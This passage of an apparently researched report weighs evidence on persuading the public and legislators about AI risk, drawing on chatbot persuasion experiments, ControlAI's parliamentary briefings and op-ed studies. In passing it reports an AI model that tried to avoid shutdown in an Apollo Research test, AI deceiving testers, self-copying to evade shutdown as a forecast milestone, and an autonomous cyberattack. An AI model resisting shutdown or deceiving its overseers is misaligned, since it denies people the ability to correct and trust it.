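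The sceptics said they would respond to demonstrations. One of the questions with the most potential to narrow the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Even this would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 points to 21.5. Progress in many other AI abilities mattered less. In the earlier tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI reached that standard in 2025, but a sceptic could accept having been ten years out and still doubt that such a system would kill anyone. Repeating the exercise after the Hugging Face incident would better test whether the sceptics respond to demonstrations as they said they would.

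These participants were about as hard to persuade as any the institute could have found. It chose the sceptics because they had heard the case for AI risk in the tournament and still put the chance of extinction below 1%. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a teacher or legislator would respond to hearing the argument for the first time. Such stubbornness also occurs outside debates about AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked on joint projects with their opponents. About 34% of answers described someone changing their beliefs, 24% described no change and 41% described the outcome as complicated.

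The debate also shows that people can agree on policy while disagreeing about probability. One sceptic saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die, because both were "too damn high". An advocate who spent 80 hours raising that person's estimate within that range would have given them no reason to support different policies.

### Conversation against a fixed message

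Human debates are slow and expensive, and each one is different. A chatbot can argue the same point with thousands of randomly assigned people, so researchers can directly compare a conversation with a fixed message. None of the experiments below is about AI risk, so they are only indirect evidence of how longer formats might work for it.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025) is the largest study. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Some participants instead read a 200-word message written by a model. On a 100-point scale, conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions by 2.9 points more than the message did (41% more). With GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points (52% more).

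A message therefore moved people by about 7 points and a conversation by about 10. But the conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and most people can read a 200-word message in about one. Nine people could read the message in the time one person spent talking, for a combined change of about 63 points. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained, or about 4 points. The nine readers' combined change would equal those 4 points if only 6% of the message's effect lasted. Conversation makes more sense when an advocate can reach only one particular person.

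Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found a similar ratio using video. In their experiment on university fees for illegal immigrants, a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate raised support for lower fees by 13.5 percentage points, and a conversation with a chatbot raised it by 20.3. The chatbots wrote about 600 words in a typical conversation, several times what anyone can say in a minute, so the people who talked to them again received more material than the comparison group.

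Other experiments found no clear advantage for conversation. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 argue against the views of about 3,700 Americans on immigration or school teaching. Participants received a single generic message, a message tailored to their characteristics, a six-turn debate, or an interview that encouraged them to find their own reasons to change their minds. Most of these approaches moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 points. Neither tailoring nor debate clearly beat the generic message, and the interview was often the least effective.

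Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, goes slightly too far in concluding that a simple argument appears to be just as effective as a tailored debate. If the generic message moved people by 3 points, the 41% to 52% advantage for conversation in the *Science* study would be 1.2 to 1.6 points. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences larger than about 1.5 points, so their result is compatible with that advantage. In both studies, one good message could have achieved most of what a conversation did.

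*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) also found no significant difference between single messages and conversations. It drew on only 12 results, eight for messages and four for conversations, and it compared AI with human persuaders, so it would miss any advantage of conversation that AI and humans shared.

A human advocate may not get the same results as these chatbots. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than human experts in written conversation. Volunteers at a street stall are rarely experts, although they can talk to people face to face.

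### Petitions and donations

Conversations can also lead to action. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, animal welfare and child poverty. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The conversations took about seven minutes, and a comparison group talked to an AI about a neutral topic.

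The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They increased donations less. In the first experiment, people gave the organisation behind the petition £0.08 more (about 5% of the money available) from a bonus payment. In the second, they were 6.1 percentage points more likely to choose that organisation over another charity.

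Telling the model to focus on facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Asking people to plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and combining all the techniques raised it by 23.7. Across the conditions of each experiment, the effect on attitudes did not predict the effect on signing.

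By contrast, in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, the messages that did best on attitudes also tended to do best on behaviour. The lack of correlation here is weak evidence on its own, because it rests on 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other. With 15 conditions, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The result for facts is stronger evidence, because it comes from a direct comparison between strategies in the second experiment. Advocates who want signatures should probably measure them when testing messages.

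The conversations changed attitudes mostly among people who didn't support the cause, and increased signing mostly among people who already did. So an audience like the one at Harvard may be a good one to ask for action, even though it is a poor one for testing persuasion. Kestin and Soares's surveys didn't measure whether anyone took any action afterwards.

### Stories about one's own life

A few extra minutes may also help people imagine a distant risk. The system tested in *The As-If Machine* uses details people give about their lives to write the opening of a story in which a policy risk affects them, then suggests continuations as they type. Participants spent six or seven minutes using it this way. Other participants read an expert's story about the same subject or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

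The table shows how much further the personal stories moved people than each alternative did, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Topic | Against expert's story | Against unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the risk feels | Science funding cuts | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| How close the risk feels | Attacks on satellites | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Support for policy | Science funding cuts | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
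| Support for policy | Attacks on satellites | 0.54 | 0.67 |

Both risks came to feel much closer, but only the satellite stories changed policy views much. The researchers suspect that people had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. In the science-funding experiment, the stories changed policy views among people who knew little about the subject, but hardly at all among everyone else. If AI risk is similar, this kind of exercise will help advocates less as the subject becomes better known.

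By contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving a chatbot personal information about the user made it only 0.4 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale. Their chatbots used the information to choose arguments, whereas the story system got people to work out the consequences for themselves. But the story experiments didn't test personalisation separately from the writing or the opening scene, and they measured opinions immediately afterwards.

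Details also risked making a story less believable. One story opened with a 14-month wait for a specialist, which some participants found vivid and others absurd. One person called a satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". That reader would find a story about extinction even harder to believe.

### Information, objections or interest

More time could help because it leaves room for more information. Hackenburg's Science study supports this for attitudes. Models told to provide facts and evidence changed opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The same methods made the models less accurate, which is a problem for an advocate whose critics will check the claims. Chen and colleagues used the same instruction and found no overall gain. The instruction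 made some models slightly more persuasive and GPT-4.1 considerably less so.

If only the information matters, a longer article with the same facts could replace a conversation. *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (Alavi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared an essay, a chat and a text-based game that presented the same five arguments about recycling or public transport. The chat was the most popular and made the topic seem more important. Game players thought they had learned less than essay readers did, but scored higher on a quiz a day later. Format can therefore matter even when the facts are the same, although neither result shows a change of opinion about policy.

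Time also lets people raise their own objections. Someone who doubts AI risk because "we can just switch it off" may ignore everything else until they hear an answer to that. The best evidence for this comes from research on conspiracy theories. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier work in which conversations with an AI substantially and durably weakened such beliefs, apparently because the AI could offer facts that addressed each person's reasons for believing them.

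But in Chen's experiments the typical participant typed only 68 words in total, enough for a few short objections, and most people were mainly reading. In Argyle's experiments, where the debates and the single messages made much the same arguments, letting people reply did not detectably increase persuasion. The sceptics in the eight-week debate had ample opportunity to raise objections and barely changed their views. Answers probably help most when a doubt rests on a particular fact. At Harvard, 13 minutes of audience questions can't have covered many of 180 people's doubts, so Kestin's habit of collecting common objections in advance may have mattered more.

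Finally, long formats may seem more persuasive only because of who stays for them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) show how much persuasion depends on people agreeing to listen. They built a chatbot for everyday use and randomly assigned 3,160 American voters to different versions. For eight weeks, one version slipped in arguments against each person's view on universal basic income whenever the conversation allowed. Another group used an ordinary version for the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

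The eight weeks changed opinions by 0.034 standard deviations and the single conversation by 0.36, about ten times as much. Even though the researchers paid people to chat and nudged them towards economic topics, 40% of the first group never had a conversation in which basic income came up. Dividing by the 60% who did gives an effect of only

0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.06

standard deviations, so passing remarks did little even when they reached people. Most people don't bring up universal basic income by themselves, and they probably don't bring up extinction either. An hour's talk gets a room's full attention, but only from people who chose to come, just as a long YouTube video keeps only the viewers who like it.

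A single experiment could separate the three explanations. Researchers would first ask people how willing they were to spend half an hour on arguments about AI. They would then randomly assign everyone, willing or not, to one of four tasks. With invented results, measured as the rise in concern on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Task | Rise in concern |
|---|---|
| Read about something unrelated | 0.1 |
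| Read a 200-word argument about AI risk | 0.4 |
| Read someone else's conversation with a chatbot about AI risk | 0.6 |
| Have such a conversation | 0.7 |

People who read someone else's conversation get as much information as the person who had it, but the answers address that person's objections instead of their own. In this example, the longer material adds 0.2 points and taking part adds 0.1. Comparing willing and reluctant people within each group would show how far the results from a volunteer audience apply to everyone else. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 2 points, measuring the effect of taking part to within 0.1 points would require about 3,000 people per group, which is feasible with a chatbot but not with Soares. If reading a conversation worked as well as having one, an advocate could hold one good conversation with a sceptic and publish the transcript.

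## Short materials for legislators and policy professionals

Legislators have less time for AI risk than the people who went to hear Nate Soares at Harvard, and most didn't choose the subject. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, notes that a British MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems. Some members of the House of Lords have none. An advocate usually gets one meeting and can leave a few pages behind.

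Advocates have been trying to make their case briefly since at least 2022, when Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and colleagues ran two competitions. The first offered $20,000 for arguments of a sentence or a short paragraph, aimed at policymakers, technology executives and machine-learning researchers. The second offered the same amount for introductory materials for the public. The organisers don't appear to have tested the winning entries on policymakers, so the prizes probably reflect what people already worried about AI found convincing.

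### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI, the campaign group whose email tool several YouTube videos promoted, has published a much more detailed account of what it shows lawmakers. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, all but 14 of them with parliamentarians themselves. About 42% were for MPs, 35% for members of the Lords and 22% for members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

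A briefing takes 45 minutes. The advocate first shows the lawmaker the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, whose signatories include Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies. Some lawmakers remark on finding Bill Gates on the list. García Martínez advises against opening with the claim that AI could cause extinction, because a lawmaker has little reason to believe this from a stranger at a campaign group. After showing the list, the advocate explains why the signatories are worried, starting with the fact that developers grow AI systems from data instead of programming them line by line, and so don't really understand how they work.

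Most of the supporting material is journalism. García Martínez brings recent newspaper articles to meetings and reports that parliamentarians usually ask to keep them. One is a Times article about a version of ChatGPT that, in a test, tried to avoid being shut down. Apollo Research, which ran the test, explains the main results in a video of under two minutes. García Martínez also cites a YouGov poll commissioned by ControlAI, in which 87% of British respondents wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release.

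The advice on wording is to keep arguments simple enough for lawmakers to repeat, since constituents and colleagues will ask them why they took a position. One parliamentarian interrupted an explanation to say, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do," so García Martínez now mentions possible next steps earlier in the conversation.

All of this is García Martínez's judgment, based on a lot of practice. García Martínez notes that parliamentarians are too polite to say that a meeting wasted their time, so ControlAI judges success by whether they sign its statement, introduce a colleague or offer to host an event. These actions are better evidence than compliments, but they don't show which part of the briefing worked. ControlAI also revises its materials and pitch every week, so lawmakers who met the team a few months apart heard somewhat different briefings.

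### What the lawmakers signed

In its British statement, ControlAI reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It asserts that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise to introduce binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

More than 100 parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement by February 2026, although staff and MPs who saw an early version had predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". This is a useful correction to the research on message themes, which might have led ControlAI to drop the word, but nobody tested whether a statement about everyday harms would have attracted more signatures. Signing was also easier than it sounds, because signatories agree only that eminent people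 have warned about extinction, which is a matter of record, and needn't believe the warning themselves.

By May 2025, about one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had met supported the campaign. Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, puts the rate at about one in two. If a third of the first 70 signed and half of all 140 did, the rate among the second 70 was

(70 − 23) ÷ 70 ≈ 67%

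unless some of the first group signed later. García Martínez's explanation is that lawmakers find it easier to sign once trusted colleagues have. After 40 or 50 had done so, supporters began introducing others and meetings became easier to get. But García Martínez also credits outside causes, including sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development, and the team had become more practised by then.

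None of these accounts has a comparison group. Lawmakers who agreed to a meeting were presumably more open to the subject than those who ignored the email, and some might have signed without a briefing, as others evidently did. An evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author reports 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. It gives a success rate of 48.5% for meetings with lawmakers who didn't already support the campaign. At that rate, 160 meetings would account for about 78 signatories, leaving 47 who signed for some other reason. The true split depends on how many meetings were follow-ups or included only staff, and some of the 47 may have heard the case from a colleague who had attended a briefing.

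### Is that fast?

The two evaluators belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they declare this conflict of interest. They compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it recruited parliamentarians unusually quickly, at about 94 a year. The total includes members of the Lords and devolved legislatures, whereas some of the other campaigns recruited only MPs. About half of ControlAI's 93 supporters at Westminster were MPs, which allows a closer comparison:

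| Campaign | MPs | Time taken | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | about 46 | 16 months | about 35 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 | 5.5 years | about 35 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate change law | 412 | 3.5 years | about 118 |

By this measure, ControlAI was about as fast as Zero Hour and much slower than People's Pledge and the Big Ask, but it had a harder task. People's Pledge had experienced political insiders, a sympathetic press and a public that already favoured a referendum. The Big Ask counted signatures on a parliamentary motion, which an MP could sign with little effort or political risk. ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament and a subject that few members had considered. Matching Zero Hour with about three people working on Parliament is still impressive, though Zero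 Hour had only one or two, supported by many volunteers.

### From signatures to legislation

Lawmakers have since gone further than signing. In December 2025, MPs debated AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber. Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025) explains that members can't vote on the subject there. The House of Lords held two debates in January 2026. In one, Lord Hunt asked about an international moratorium on superintelligence and warned of the technology's "huge risks", according to lovkush's *A pause on superintelligent AI?* In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and others proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI models in an emergency.

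In September, Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support. Their request was far stronger than the original statement, which suggests that ControlAI's supporters became more committed or that the campaign found new ones who already were. But the government said the bill was not the right approach. Sobel introduced it under a procedure that gives a backbencher a few minutes to propose a law, and such bills rarely pass without government support.

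ControlAI can therefore claim a good deal of parliamentary activity but no change in the law. Backbenchers don't have ministers' powers, so this isn't a criticism of its materials. But it does mean that a count of signatures measures how well the briefings work on the people who are easiest to meet.

### Debates with members of parliament

The Existential Risk Observatory tried a more public format, putting politicians on stage with experts on existential risk. It hoped to inform both the politicians and an audience of journalists, scientists and other opinion-makers. Politicians who agree to speak have to prepare something to say, which a private briefing doesn't require.

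The events may not have changed the politicians much, because those who agreed to take part were already interested. Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz, a Dutch MP, spoke at one of them, a debate in Amsterdam. The venue's announcement, Pakhuis de Zwijger's *AI existential risk and what to do about it*, mentions that parliament had already unanimously accepted her motion calling for more research on AI safety, so the motion can't be a result of the debate.

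The Observatory and the AI company Conjecture held another event in Britain before the government's 2023 summit on AI safety. The announcement listed a talk by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a speech by the Conservative MP Sir Robert Buckland and a panel discussion (*AI Summit Talks Navigating Existential Risk*). The organisers wanted to discuss what the summit should achieve, which gave participants a decision to argue about. But the summit was already going to happen, and one evening's influence on it would be almost impossible to detect.

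### Opinion articles tested on policy professionals

The closest controlled evidence on short articles is in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018), which reports nearly the same experiment on members of the public and on people who work in politics or policy.

Coppock and colleagues recruited the public sample of 3,571 people from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and randomly assigned them to read one of five published opinion articles or nothing. All five articles argued for libertarian positions, such as a flat income tax. They looked as they had in newspapers like the New York Times, with the masthead and the author's affiliation. Readers spent two to four minutes on them. Everyone then answered questions about all five subjects, and again after 10 and 30 days.

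For the second sample, the researchers emailed 32,498 journalists, academics, lobbyists, congressional staff, state policymakers, financiers and other professionals. They offered no payment, because many officials can't accept gifts. They used four of the articles, and each participant read one or none. According to *Errata on Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*, which corrects some of the published figures, 2,181 people took part and 1,358 answered a follow-up survey ten days later.

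The table shows how far each article moved its readers towards the author's position on a seven-point scale, compared with people who read nothing:

| Article | Public | Policy professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Fund railways through user fees | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Adopt a flat tax | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| Replace the veterans' health system with vouchers | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| Wall Street benefits ordinary people | 0.92 | 0.79 |
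| Politicians bully climate sceptics | 0.43 | not tested |

The four articles that both groups read had an average effect of 0.74 points on the public and 0.42 on the professionals, a bit more than half as much. The effect on the professionals is still substantial, since it is equivalent to 0.28 points on a five-point scale, near the top of the usual 0.05-to-0.3 range for single short messages aimed at the general public.

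The professionals spent about half a minute longer on the veterans article than the public did, but it barely changed their confidence in the veterans' system. It did have a small effect when the researchers combined several questions on the subject. People's attention to an article is evidently a poor guide to whether it persuades them, so a lawmaker who asks an advocate to let them keep the clippings has not necessarily been persuaded.

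About half of the immediate effect remained in the later surveys. Among the public, nearly all the fading happened in the first ten days, with little change between then and day 30. The later surveys also reduce the risk of a demand effect, because people had not just read the article when they answered. The articles had little effect on opinions about the other subjects, so readers seem to have responded to the arguments themselves.

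Some features of the study limit how well its findings apply to AI and legislators. Only about 7% of the professionals Coppock and colleagues emailed took part, and people with time for an unpaid survey may be more willing to consider an argument. Few if any participants were members of a national legislature. Two of the researchers worked at the Cato Institute, the libertarian think tank whose scholars wrote most of the articles, although random assignment and the published data leave little room for bias. Finally, the study measured opinions, and a legislator can agree with an article without taking any political risk to act on it.

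*Study shows newspaper op-eds change minds* (2018), a Yale press release, gives the researchers' estimate that an op-ed costs between 50 cents and $3 per person persuaded, but few of those people are policymakers.

### A research briefing for Brazilian mayors

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, measured what politicians did after a briefing as well as what they thought. They worked with Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities, a non-partisan association that was holding a convention for mayors. From a sample of 1,818 mayors of small and medium-sized municipalities, they randomly invited 881 to an optional briefing and used the other 937 as a comparison group.

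The session lasted 45 minutes, the same length as a ControlAI briefing. A local presenter described studies showing that people are more likely to pay their taxes if they receive a reminder letter. At the end, the mayors got a printed brief summarising the research. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked officials in each municipality whether it was sending such letters.

In the comparison group, 32% of municipalities were. Attending the session raised this by 10 percentage points. But only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, so the effect of sending an invitation was

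10 × 0.379 ≈ 3.8 points

An organisation that plans to invite 100 lawmakers should use the smaller figure and expect about four extra adoptions. This estimate is also fairly uncertain. Officials answered in 81% of the municipalities, and with that many responses, a simple comparison of the two groups has a margin of error of almost 5 percentage points on the effect of an invitation.

Even so, this is the best evidence that a short briefing can lead to a new policy. It doesn't show that the research findings persuaded the mayors. As Hjort and colleagues acknowledge, some mayors may simply have learned that reminder letters exist, and a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well.

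In a separate experiment, 764 Brazilian officials, mostly mayors, could give up tickets in a prize draw to see the results of a study on early childhood programmes. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36, and more for studies with larger samples. Learning the results changed their beliefs about how well such programmes work, although about a quarter kept the same estimate. So politicians seem to care about the quality of evidence when it's easy to see.

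Reminder letters are among the easiest policies to adopt because they are cheap, they bring in money, hardly anyone lobbies against them, and a mayor can introduce them without legislative approval. A ban on superintelligence has none of these advantages. A better parallel in AI policy would be a small measure that a legislator can take alone, such as submitting a parliamentary question or asking a committee to hear a particular witness.

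### Fifteen minutes before a meeting

Suppose an advocate will arrive in fifteen minutes to ask a legislator to co-sponsor a bill on AI incident reports. The legislator's aide knows little about AI and has to tell the legislator what to expect. The advocate can send the aide a 500-word newspaper article, a ten-minute explainer video or a two-page brief of about 1,000 words. At 240 words a minute, the article takes about two minutes to read and the brief about four.

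| | Newspaper article | Video | Two-page brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time left afterwards | 13 minutes | 5 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Trust in the source | Highest, if the aide respects the newspaper | Depends on the presenter | Lowest, since it comes from a campaign |
| Ease of checking | Moderate | Poor | Best, if it gives its sources |
| Ease of passing on | Good | Poor before a meeting | Good |
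| Specific request | Usually absent | Usually aimed at the public | Can name the bill and the action |

The reading times are calculated, and most of the other entries are judgments. The evidence on trust is suggestive: people who trust a news outlet tend to find its items more persuasive. The opinion articles that shifted policy professionals' views also bore the names of well-known publications, but no group read the same text without the name, so its effect is unknown. García Martínez's practice of showing signatories and press articles also assumes that trusted sources make a message more persuasive. A brief can gain some of this trust by citing sources that the legislature already uses. For example, the House of Lords Library, which prepares impartial briefings for members, reports that some experts consider loss of control an existential risk, and that experts disagree about when, if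 ever, it will become a significant one. An aide may well find that disagreement even if the advocate leaves it out.

The Brazilian officials' preference for larger studies indirectly supports making claims easy to check by stating where each one comes from and how strong the evidence is. Campaigns can also easily copy errors from each other's materials. A volunteer, Torres, offers a printable briefing and a one-page guide for meetings, with advice said to come from more than 140 "congressional briefings". The number appears to be García Martínez's, and those briefings were for British lawmakers. An American aide who noticed the mistake might reasonably question the other claims.

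Coppock and colleagues cite a study claiming that lawmakers routinely circulate opinion articles to persuade colleagues during legislative debates. An aide can also underline a sentence on paper and hand it over in person. If the legislator doubts that an AI system has ever deceived its testers, a two-minute video clip of one doing so could be worth the time, though ten minutes of general explanation probably wouldn't be.

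Ending with a specific request has somewhat better support, though none of it comes from a direct test on legislators. When chatbots asked people to sign petitions, getting them to plan when and how they would act worked better than giving them facts. The Brazilian session was about one policy that each mayor could adopt. García Martínez also attributes ControlAI's signatures to a clear request, but every lawmaker in those meetings got one, so there is no comparison group.

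If the advocate can send only one item, the brief is the best choice here because the aide needs to know what the bill does and what the legislator has to decide. Sending both the brief and the article would be better, since the aide could read them in about six minutes and have nine left to check a claim and write the legislator a short note. The article should come first if the aide has never heard of AI risk and might ignore a campaign's document.

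ControlAI could test this by randomly choosing which item each office receives before a briefing. It would need many meetings. If 140 offices were split equally between two versions and about half of them signed, the margin of error on the difference would be 17 percentage points, so the test would detect only a very large advantage.

### Voters, lobbyists and events

The choice of handout may hardly matter, since legislators may respond mainly to voters, organised interests and the news. Two recent reactions, neither of which needed an explainer, offer some support. Koopman (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning*, reports that the British Parliament invited Jacob Coxon to give evidence after his public warnings about AI. In the United States, the Hugging Face attack led Senator Josh Hawley to write a letter with 16 questions about what had happened and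 how OpenAI had responded (IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

Companies also have far more access to decision-makers. From late 2024 to late 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 meetings between British ministers and the AI industry or its supporters, compared with about one for ControlAI. In the department responsible for technology, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Ministers have good reasons to talk to companies, and the count doesn't show what anyone said. But Sobel's bill ran into trouble with the government, and ControlAI had spent most of its effort on backbenchers.

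The two campaigns in the comparison that contributed to major changes, the Big Ask and the People's Pledge, both had strong public support. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs for the Big Ask, and the government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign began. ControlAI's tools have helped more than 30,000 people in Britain and the United States contact their lawmakers, and García Martínez thinks these messages made MPs more willing to engage.

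ControlAI's own figures suggest that messages rarely persuade a lawmaker by themselves. Its British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails, which the group estimates led directly to between 5 and 10 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Nearly half of the meetings with unconvinced lawmakers produced one. (The comparison flatters meetings, because a lawmaker who accepts one is already half willing, and some may have accepted because constituents had written.)

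The main reply to the sceptic is that pressure from voters and interest groups works best on subjects legislators already understand. An MP who has debated taxation for 20 years is unlikely to learn much about it from a two-page brief. But García Martínez found that 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly through occasional use of chatbots. One staff member thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes", and one parliamentarian believed that a company's board would stop any project with unacceptable risks. A briefing can correct mistakes like these more directly than constituency mail can.

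Legislators can also respond to the same event in different ways. After the Hugging Face attack, a lawmaker could have called for compulsory incident reports, a ban on superintelligence, stronger cybersecurity or more spending on American AI to stay ahead. Someone who had already explained the issue and left a brief with a specific proposal would have had a better chance of influencing that choice. This argument is plausible and fits what happened in Britain, where a bill was ready when public attention rose, but one case can't confirm it.

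Random invitations could show whether ControlAI's briefings lead legislators to raise the subject of superintelligence. In a parliament of 600 members where it has not yet worked, ControlAI could invite a random 300 in the first six months and the rest afterwards. Both groups would see the same news and hear from the same lobbyists. After the first six months, researchers could search the official record to count how many members of each group had asked a question or made a speech about superintelligence. If 10% of the uninvited members had done so, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 5 points. If a third of invited members accepted, a briefing would have to make a member about 14 points more likely to raise the subject for the effect to be clear. Given ControlAI's reported success rates, its briefings should be able to produce an effect that large if they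 caused most of the signatures.
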